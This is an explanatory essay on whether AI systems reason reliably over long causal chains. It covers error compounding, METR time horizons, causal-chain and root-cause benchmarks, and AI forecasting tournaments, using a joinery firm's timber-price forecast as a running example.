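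The model's accuracy could have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because of its own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length explained part of the drop. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it occurs because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a record full of them.

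For models with more than 200 billion parameters, the length of the conversation alone had almost no effect on accuracy, but their own earlier errors still reduced it. Reasoning before each answer removed the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. In their reasoning, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that answered directly, while telling them to check their work helped only partly.

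Reasoning also greatly increased the number of words a model could handle in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could not manage more than six at 80% accuracy. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step. These were the leading models of 2025, and the task is artificial, but the gain is so large that figures for models that answer directly are a poor guide to those that reason first.

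### Ord's half-life and METR's task lengths

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses more realistic tasks than adding up numbers, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The model usually works several times faster than the expert.

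Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that one simple rule could explain METR's early results. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task contains, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

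Doubling the length of a task then squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. The rule predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes. METR had measured 15 minutes, and the difference was within the margin of error.

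Ord noticed that people did not fit the rule. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. Under the rule, that implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People may be better at repairing mistakes, or the data may have mixed people of different abilities, which would produce the same pattern even if each of them followed the rule.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) uses this second possibility to challenge how researchers interpret such curves. Later analyses had found that AI success rates also fall more slowly than a half-life predicts, and Ord had concluded in 2026 that an agent's failure rate probably declines during a task. Zhao shows that the curves can't establish this decline, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

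Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones, and a benchmark has equal numbers of both at each task length. The agent's average success rate is 55% on one-hour tasks, 38% on two-hour tasks and 25% on four-hour tasks. A single half-life fitted to the one-hour figure would predict 30% at two hours and 9% at four. The agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but it seems to become more reliable as it goes on because the long tasks it completes are almost all easy ones.

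In METR's data, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a fair coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all have ended the same way only 3% of the time. An average success rate of 50% is therefore a poor predictor of how an agent will do on a particular task.

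Zhao also tested the half-life account's assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. This also undermines the simple formula, because p depends on n. A model that estimates single links well may therefore do worse when it has to estimate thirty at once.

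METR's horizons have grown quickly despite these problems of interpretation. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, was published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours, Ord's original rule gives an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. These figures depend on the rule being accurate, but they suggest that a model that can do a week's work may be dependable only on much shorter tasks.

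The growth in time horizons is better established than their lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a horizon measured at 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92. In May 2026, METR described its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Its November update added longer tasks and some that call for judgement, and models did worse on the judgement tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Deciding whether a joinery firm should buy two years' supply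 of timber is more like these judgement tasks than like a programming task with an automatic test.

### Noticing and repairing errors

People have used the pⁿ formula to argue that language models can never be reliable over long tasks. Sinha and colleagues trace their two assumptions to 2023 slides by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, one of which is titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" means that the model generates one token after another.) The obvious reply is that models, like people, can fix their mistakes.

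How much error correction helps depends on when the model finds its errors. Suppose a model makes an error in 1% of its steps but later corrects nine out of ten. Lasting errors then occur in 0.1% of steps, and the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 to 693. The chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but ten times more slowly. The exponential decline disappears if the model can test the finished result and keep working until it passes, as a programmer does with software. The number of steps then matters much less than whether the test catches every serious error and how many attempts the model can make.

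*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the study in which METR introduced time horizons, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and the ability to adapt to mistakes. Software is unusually well suited to correcting mistakes, because a crash shows the agent that something is wrong. Sinha and colleagues' task gave no such signal, and they accept that their measure of success doesn't account for self-correction. An AI advisor writing about timber is in much the same position as their models, because no error appears when it overestimates the chance of quota cuts.

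A second problem with the formula is that nobody knows how many steps to count. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had almost no effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of them barely lowered the models' scores. If a model can get a step wrong, or leave it out, and still reach the right answer, multiplying the accuracy of all its written steps underestimates its chance of being right. The finding also means that a reader who checks a written argument and finds no errors can't be sure the model reached its conclusion that way.

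### When a program checks every step

Mathematics offers the best conditions for long chains of reasoning. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, every step must follow from the definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules. If one step out of ten thousand is wrong, Lean rejects the proof. An accepted proof therefore contains no invalid steps, no matter how error-prone its author is.

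Checking each step can also matter far more than the model's accuracy. A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right but can't find its errors has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of writing 10,000 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right only half the time, but can submit every step to a checker and make up to 20 attempts, fails all 20 attempts at a given step about once in a million. It therefore has about a 99% chance of completing all 10,000 steps. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that someone has already divided the proof into suitable steps and that the attempts are independent.

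Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus pairs a model with Lean in this way. Quanta Magazine presents such combinations as one reason AI has become so strong in mathematics and programming. Another is that when a computer can mark a proof or program as right or wrong, developers also get a clear signal to train on.

Models can also produce long, correct arguments without a checker. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model had reasoned without the proof checker Lean. Mathematicians can still check such a proof line by line afterward. The objection that errors must accumulate until a long argument becomes worthless therefore applies where neither the model nor anyone else can tell a good step from a bad one, but not to AI in general.

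### Correct reasoning about uncertain events

None of this makes the timber story more likely. Suppose calculating the chain's probability takes five operations, and the advisor gets each one right 99% of the time. It then has a 95% chance of reaching the correct answer, which is that the story has a 1.2% chance of happening on the firm's figures. An advisor or reader who confuses these two probabilities will treat a careful argument for an unlikely event as evidence that the event will happen.

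Proofs avoid this problem because a valid step from true premises always gives a true conclusion, so the next step can build on it with no loss of certainty. A causal link with a probability of 0.4 remains uncertain however well the advisor understands it. Lean could verify that 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.012, but not that Canadian authorities cut quotas after 40% of severe fire seasons. A model can also replace a rejected proof step with a better one, but the firm can't control whether a Canadian summer is wet or dry.

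A more reliable advisor can improve the estimate of a chain's probability. An agent able to do a week's work could go through decades of Canadian records without losing its place, and could notice that it had counted some quota cuts twice. Suppose it then finds that cuts followed only one severe season in ten. The probability of the second link falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and, if the other links stay the same, the probability of the whole chain falls from 1.2% to 0.3%.

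## Tests of AI causal chains against known answers

An advisor can calculate correctly and still be wrong about what causes what. To test for this, researchers ask models to build a causal chain, or to recover one from a story or a set of records, and then check the result. The most informative tests use causes that the researchers set up themselves, for example by breaking part of a software system.

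### Filling in the steps between cause and effect

The October 2025 study *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* took 276 causal claims from discussions of climate change on Reddit and X, such as that carbon dioxide emissions make the oceans more acidic. It asked nine models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, to write every chain of events that could connect each cause to its effect. The models produced more than 16,000 chains, typically with four or five links.

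No set of correct answers exists for these chains, so the researchers checked whether the models judged their own links consistently. The models confirmed most links when asked about them one at a time. When the researchers swapped cause and effect, the models still confirmed the link about half the time. Some of these reversed links are true because of feedback. For example, warming melts ice, and the loss of ice causes more warming because the surface then reflects less sunlight. But feedback can't explain why the models' answers depended on the wording of the question. Changing "Does A cause B?" to "Is B caused by A?" altered at most 24% of a model's answers about the original links, but 25% to 51% of its answers about the reversed ones.

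Ten master's and doctoral students of communication then rated 36 of o1's chains, four to a chain. A majority accepted every link in 27 of the chains and found 24 logically coherent. These ratings are a poor guide, though, because the students barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.08 for the links and 0.04 for coherence, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One chain ran from rich countries through industry and fossil fuels to a stronger greenhouse effect, then back to rich countries, and on through overconsumption to climate change. Two of its four raters called it coherent. The models' verdicts on the links were no better a guide, as they differed from the students' majority view on half of the chains.

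Checking links one at a time can also miss faults in the chain as a whole. In the study's example, cold weather narrows the blood vessels, which raises blood pressure, which causes a stroke, which causes death. Each link is true in some cases, but an ordinary cold day doesn't raise blood pressure enough to cause a stroke. The timber story has the same weakness. "Nordic mills will run short" could mean a few late deliveries or a year without stock, and only the second is likely to raise prices by 40%.

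The benchmark *Com²* has 500 questions about chains that fail in this way. Each question asks for the long-term outcome of an event, and one wrong option is the end of a chain whose links do not carry the effect through, for instance because the setting changes halfway. GPT-4o answered 80.6% of questions about simple chains correctly, but only 48.4% of these. None of the 16 models tested, including those trained to reason at length, reached 50%. Accuracy was between 24% and 34% when the question added a sudden event that broke the usual chain. GPT-4o-mini wrote the chains and the answers, so some answers may be wrong. However, people who saw the underlying causal graphs chose the expected answer 92% of the time across the main set of questions.

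### Stories told backwards

Reading a causal chain should be easier than inventing one, since the text states what caused what. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reading in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, using about 2,500 short stories, each based on a chain of 4 to 20 events. Three graduate students who read a sample of 150 stories correctly recovered the order of events more than 98% of the time.

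GPT-4o, the main model in the study, did very well when a story told the events in causal order, but much worse when it began with the final effect and worked backwards. In one such story, a charity fundraiser took place because of a successful wine tasting, which someone had organised because of an art exhibition. The model often assumed that whichever event came first in the text was the cause. Its accuracy fell as the backwards stories got longer. The same happened with chains of three to nine real causes and effects, which the researchers told partly in sentences from Wikipedia and other websites.

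News reports often begin with the outcome. An article might open with a jump in timber prices, then mention a shortage at the mills, and explain only at the end that a storm had closed the roads. An advisor with this weakness could read the article and tell the firm that high prices caused the shortage.

Models also relied on their general knowledge. Yamin and colleagues tested models on stories that fitted this knowledge and on stories that contradicted it, such as one in which riverbank erosion eventually leads to higher prices. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about whether one event caused another.

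| Type of story | Direct answer | Answer after written reasoning | Answer from an extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's wording, fits its knowledge | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Model's wording, contradicts its knowledge | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Real sentences, fit its knowledge | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Real sentences, contradict its knowledge | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

For the last column, the model first listed all the causal links in the story, and the researchers read the answer off that list without asking the model again. The lists were almost always right, so the model could extract the correct chain from the text, but it didn't rely on that chain when it answered a question directly. In the tests with backwards stories, giving the model both its own list and the original story removed the benefit of using the list.

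Suppose the firm gives its advisor a report that Canadian authorities raised logging quotas after this year's fires to let companies salvage the burned trees. An advisor that expects fires to reduce logging might still answer that quotas will fall. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may interpret such reports more accurately, but the firm should check that an answer agrees with the documents it supplied.

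### Causes found in unrelated data

An advisor may also have to judge from raw records whether one thing causes another. If the recovery rate is 40% both for patients who take a pill and for those who don't, the records give no reason to think the pill works. Psychologists use data like these to study the illusion of causality, in which people see a cause where there is none.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 lists of this kind, each covering 20 to 100 patients. The models rated each treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), and the researchers counted 0 as the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini averaged 75.7 and never answered 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 40.5 and answered 0 in 4.6% of cases, while Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 33.1 and answered 0 in 20.5%.

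Some of the lists concerned real treatments, such as paracetamol for fever. A rating above 0 is reasonable there, because data from a few dozen patients shouldn't outweigh everything else a model has learned about paracetamol. That reason doesn't apply to invented drugs and diseases, which received ratings at least as high. Carro and colleagues accept that models may avoid the ends of a rating scale, which would push every score above 0 even if a model detected no effect. They also didn't ask the models to reason before answering, or test people on the same lists. The exact scores therefore mean little, but the scale alone can't easily explain an average of 75.7 for treatments with no visible effect.

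In the timber case, the equivalent records would show that prices jumped after one in 20 severe fire seasons and after one in 20 mild ones, so the firm would have no reason to watch the fires. An advisor could still build a convincing story around a severe season that preceded a jump.

### Tracing software failures

Software engineers face a practical version of this problem. A large online service consists of many small programs that depend on one another, so a fault in one can spread and set off an alarm several programs away. Engineers then have to trace the fault back to its origin, which they call root cause analysis. Like the firm asking why prices have risen, they know the outcome and need to find the chain of events that led to it.

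Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) is a benchmark of 335 failures in three companies' systems, with more than 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. A model receives a description of a failure and has to find its cause in these records. In January 2025, the best system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an agent designed for the task, solved 11.3% of the cases.

Results since then depend heavily on the test. *DataTrace* (November 2026) reports that strong models still solve well under half of the *OpenRCA* cases. Leading models also scored below 50% in May on *ITBench-AA* (2026), a test from Artificial Analysis and IBM in which agents diagnose faults in live systems. But GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon got full marks on *RCA Bench*, a benchmark from Edge Delta, which sells monitoring software. Some tests may be too easy. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*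 (2025) argues that oversimplified benchmarks have probably made diagnostic methods look better than they are. To build a harder test, the study caused 9,152 faults and kept 1,430 of the resulting failures.

According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), the *OpenRCA* agent often leaves some files unread and tends to blame the first anomaly it finds. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes how an agent can create its own false evidence. If it tries to contact a program at the wrong address, the connection fails, and the agent may treat that failure as a symptom of the original fault.

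### Grading the whole path

The original *OpenRCA* checks only whether the agent names the right cause. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) points out that this check can't show whether the agent reasoned from evidence or had "keyword luck". Several 2026 benchmarks therefore also grade the intermediate steps.

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on 500 failures that engineers had caused deliberately. Because the researchers knew where each fault began, they could follow its effects forward to the alarm and record the true path. On average, the models named the exact set of faulty programs in only 20.7% of cases. They named at least one faulty program in 76.0% of cases but connected it to the alarm by a verified path in only 61.5%, so almost one in five of these at least partly correct answers lacked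 a sound explanation.

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how agents reach their answers. They ran nine agent designs on 500 of the 1,430 deliberate failures, mostly with the model Qwen3.5-Plus, and repeated the test of one design with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows the percentage of faults for which some of these agents found the origin, by the number of links between the origin and the alarm.

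| Agent and model | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet | 88.2 | 88.6 | 96.8 | 85.7 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen | 85.5 | 82.0 | 66.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude Code, Qwen | 89.5 | 79.8 | 68.1 | 57.1 |
| AIQ, Qwen | 86.8 | 82.0 | 59.6 | 42.9 |
| *OpenRCA* agent, Qwen | 58.6 | 46.9 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

These agents did much worse on long chains with Qwen. ThinkDepth.ai showed no steady decline with Sonnet, so longer chains don't necessarily lead to worse diagnoses. Judging by the percentages in the last column, only about 21 failures had five links, so a single case changes a score by nearly five points.

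The stronger model was not better at everything. After each investigation, the agent drew a map of how the fault had spread. Lu and colleagues scored the links in this map from 0 to 1 with the formula:

score = 2 × (correct links) / (links the agent named + links in the true path)

When ThinkDepth.ai found the right origin, its average score for the links in the path was 0.67 with Sonnet and 0.66 with Qwen. An agent scores 4/6, or 0.67, if it names three links when the true path has three and gets two of them right. Changing the model raised the share of correct origins from 79.2% to 90.0%, but the accounts behind the correct answers remained about equally incomplete. The agents did better at listing which programs the fault had affected, scoring 0.82 and 0.83. A program's odd behavior is visible in the records, but an agent has to infer which program passed the fault to which.

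Lu and colleagues also read all 154 investigations in which ThinkDepth.ai reached the wrong answer. In 68% of those with Qwen and 54% of those with Sonnet, the agent claimed that a fault had passed from one program to another without testing that connection. In 52% and 26% respectively, it never compared the records with a period before the failure, so it could mistake a long-standing oddity for a new problem. The failed investigations took about eight more rounds of queries than the successful ones, so a long search is a poor sign of a reliable answer. The researchers then built a tool that targets such mistakes by making agents gather and verify evidence. It raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across the settings they tried, so these omissions probably cause some of the wrong answers.

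### An incident analysis with half the data missing

Benchmarks give an agent a complete set of records, but a company's own data may have gaps that nobody has noticed. Will Larson, who manages software engineers, describes in *Make no assumptions* how he used an AI agent to analyse data from his company's incident-tracking tool and see how its technical incidents were changing over time. The results showed fewer data-related incidents than he expected.

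Larson compared the results with the incident discussions in the company's chat system and found that the tool had returned only incidents that someone had assigned to a team when the alarm went off. This left out about half of the relevant ones. Once the agent had assigned the others, the results made sense. Larson writes that if he had accepted the first analysis, he would have reached the "perfectly wrong conclusion" and could easily have pushed a team into solving a problem that did not exist.

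This is one practitioner's report, and a human analyst could have missed the same gap. The first analysis counted incidents rather than tracing a causal chain, but Larson is concerned about the plans people build on such a count, since a mistake in it affects every later step. He caught the error because he already had a rough idea of the right answer. The joinery firm's manager has no rough idea how often Canadian authorities cut quotas, and would find it harder to notice that half the records were missing.

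### Right endpoints reached through wrong steps

Advice can be useful even if the advisor reached the right conclusion through wrong steps. An engineer who learns from an AI agent which program is faulty can restart it and end the failure, even if the agent was wrong about how the fault spread. But if the engineer instead cuts the connection that supposedly carried the fault, the repair won't work if the agent was wrong about that connection.

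In the timber case, even if prices rose 40%, there would still be an 80% chance that some part of the fire story was wrong. Timber already in the warehouse would protect the firm whatever caused the rise, but other precautions depend on the story being right. For example, paying a Nordic mill to reserve timber that American builders would otherwise buy would help little if a strike closed the ports.

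A wrong story can also make people change their plans for the wrong reason. If the Canadian summer is wet, a manager who believes the fire story may conclude that the danger has passed and cancel the purchase. But by the firm's figures, the chance of a 40% rise has fallen only from 6% to 5%, because the other causes, such as storms and strikes, are as likely as before.

The manager may also trust the advisor too much after a correct forecast, even if a strike caused the price rise. The same problem affects tests of coding agents. *DataTrace* cites research in which 0.5% to 23.2% of passing solutions, depending on the model, came from chaotic or unverified work. Ranking the models by the quality of that work gave a different order from ranking them by passes. Wrong steps can also be a sign that the answer is wrong. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) catalogues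 16 common reasoning failures in six models that diagnosed software faults, and reports that some of them predicted whether the final diagnosis was correct.

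## Forecasting tournaments and conditional questions

If the advisor puts the chance of a 40% price rise at 6%, the firm can't tell from one outcome whether that was a good forecast, but it could judge several hundred such forecasts together. Forecasting tournaments collect forecasts by having entrants give probabilities for future events, and the organisers later score those probabilities against what happened. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate in them as the best human forecasters. But most tournament questions are about single events, whereas a causal chain needs a conditional forecast at each link, and there is much less evidence about how accurate conditional forecasts are.

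### What the scores mean

A tournament question needs a deadline and a clear rule for settling it. An example is whether a named timber index will be at least 40% higher on a certain date. Many tournaments use the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

A low score can still reflect poor forecasting when the event is rare. Suppose timber prices jump 40% in 5% of two-year periods. A forecaster who knows only this and always answers 5% would average 0.0475. An advisor that found a new story convincing each time and always answered 30% would average 0.11, which is more than twice as bad but still well below the 0.25 from always answering 50%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, therefore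 compares their scores with the score a constant forecast would get.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, one of the main forecasting tournaments for AI. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe it in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The tournament releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of riots. The other half are "market questions" from prediction sites, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty so that it can compare forecasters who answered different questions.

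### AI forecasters in late 2026

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in earlier tournaments. In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would catch up around November 2026.

AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute's test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, far too high to show one. The p-values for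 the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. Such results can't prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate, and the institute described them as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest between AI bots and ten professional forecasters it selected. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. Metaculus's 95% confidence interval for the spring result ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots.

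In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Even a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question.

Bots also compete against the public in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer cup in August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the rankings come from Metaculus's own leaderboard.

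### Specialised systems and chat models

Most of these results come from specialised systems, whereas the joinery firm is more likely to type its question into an ordinary chatbot. Cassi's system, for example, generates sub-questions and search queries, collects recent information and filters it for relevance. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final figure.

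The blogger Scott Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he expected them to match top humans by the end of the year. However, an average over many questions can hide subjects on which a model forecasts badly. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for real-time forecasts of American inflation and found them largely inaccurate and out of date. Its simulated forecasts of past inflation were about as good as existing benchmarks. One possible reason is that the model had already read about those periods in training. A chatbot's success at "predicting" past timber prices would therefore be poor evidence that it can predict them for the next two years.

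### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the institute's report in *Not So Fast*, objecting that ForecastBench compares the latest AI with forecasts that superforecasters made once, in July 2024. They worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The institute extrapolates statistically to cover the two years since. It had warned in its report that this becomes less reliable over time, and it announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

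Metaculus's contest avoids an old human baseline because its professionals compete every season. Good Judgment cited that contest as evidence that humans lead "by a large margin". That fairly described the 2025 results, but not the 2026 leads of 1.25 and 0.26 points.

Good Judgment also suspected that AI systems were copying the market. ForecastBench's tournament shows entrants a recent market price for each market question, and Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. The Financial Times tested an AI system on past American interest-rate decisions, and Good Judgment says the system matched the market while relying heavily on market prices. Superforecasters were certain that rates would be cut in September 2025, when market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. They were right, but one correct forecast isn't enough to establish that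 their certainty was justified. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much copying is worth from ForecastBench's data. The table uses ForecastBench's index, on which higher scores are better, unlike the Brier score. Perfect forecasts score 100, and answering 50% to every question scores about 50.

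| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price. None clearly beat it after a correction for running so many tests, since a few entries would look good by luck. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and both beat the price in uncorrected tests. Copying the market price would not explain that, although luck might explain part of it. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so seeing them gave Cassi no advantage over the superforecasters.

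The institute told Dominus that tournament entrants can use tools, so the latest market price is the right standard for judging them. Dominus acknowledges that the institute had already disclosed all of these effects, and objects mainly to how other people use its figures. For the joinery firm, the important comparison is between the first two rows. Showing the test models a market price raised their scores by about 16 points, and there is probably no such price for a two-year jump in European timber prices. Some of the test models date from 2024, so the 51.5 is weak evidence about a current chatbot that can search for news.

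The firm's question also has a longer horizon than most of the questions behind the results. The questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament all closed within about five months. ForecastBench's original design included forecasts of up to ten years, but it began in 2024, so even its three-year forecasts have not yet come due.

### Why conditional forecasts are harder to score

An advisor can be accurate about single events and wrong about the links between them. On the firm's figures, the chance of a 40% price rise is 30% after the first four events of the story and 5% otherwise, which gives 6% overall. Suppose an advisor believes that the rise is 90% likely after those events and 2.5% likely otherwise. Its overall forecast is also 6%:

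0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.025 = 0.036 + 0.024 = 0.060

Both sets of beliefs would get the same score in a tournament that covered only the price rise. The difference would matter only if the mills ran short after the fires, the quota cuts and the American orders. The firm would then face either a 30% chance of a price rise or near certainty of one, depending on which beliefs were right.

Testing the link directly is slow, because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. With the firm's figures, the first four events all happen in 4% of cases, so an organiser who wanted 30 usable results for the last link of stories like this one would need about 750 stories. Alexander notes a related difficulty with prediction markets, which have to refund every bet when the condition fails.

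The first version of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) came close to testing the links in a causal chain. Half of its 1,000 questions paired two ordinary ones, and models had to give a probability for each combination of outcomes, such as both events happening or only the first. By the chain rule, those probabilities imply conditional forecasts. But the researchers didn't give the paired questions to people, because expert forecasters are expensive, so the results can't show how models compare with superforecasters on them. The pairs also joined existing questions from the same source, which might concern a stock index and a football tournament, so few would resemble a link between a shortage and a price.

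The Forecasting Research Institute later tested models on conditional questions, around late 2025. Alexander, who spoke to people at the institute, writes that models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. He gives no scores, names no models and doesn't describe the questions, so his account is some evidence of a gap but not of its size. Models have also improved a good deal since then.

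The experts Alexander consulted expected AI to get gradually better at conditional forecasting as models became more capable. In November 2026 they still thought AI was worse at it than top superforecasters, and wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. They were preparing a new benchmark, with results due in a few months.

People are already using these forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a commercial service that forecasts an outcome with and without a condition. It produces both forecasts together to keep them coherent, but as with the earlier coherence checks, this doesn't make them accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard on which four leading models estimate the risk of disasters. In September, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause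 a global catastrophe by 2030 was 0.47%. Under the assumption that AI capabilities would grow faster than the model had forecast, each model's estimate was typically 1.42 times as high. Nobody will be able to score the 2030 forecasts for several years, and the conditional ones can be scored only if their conditions come true.

Tournament results therefore give the firm more reason to trust an AI's direct forecast of a price rise than the probability it assigns to any one link in the chain. Even an accurate conditional forecast would not show whether the shortage caused the rise or only came before it.

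### Forecasts written as stories

The form of a request can also affect the accuracy of the answer. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models 464 questions from Metaculus, along with summaries of news articles. In one prompt, Lu asked for a forecast directly and told the model to consider what could raise or lower the probability, then give a range before its final figure. In the other, Lu asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discussed what had happened. Lu told the model emphatically that the two were never wrong.

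Earlier research had suggested that fiction might help models forecast. Pham and Cunningham found that GPT-4 was good at predicting Grammy winners when it told a story about a family watching the ceremony. Lu found that fiction made most models' forecasts worse. The table shows Brier scores for seven of the models, based on the median of five answers to each question. Lu used the smaller set of questions to check for leaks, because its news articles were collected on the day each question opened.

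| Model | 334 questions: direct | 334 questions: story | 130 questions: direct | 130 questions: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| o3-pro | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.131 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |

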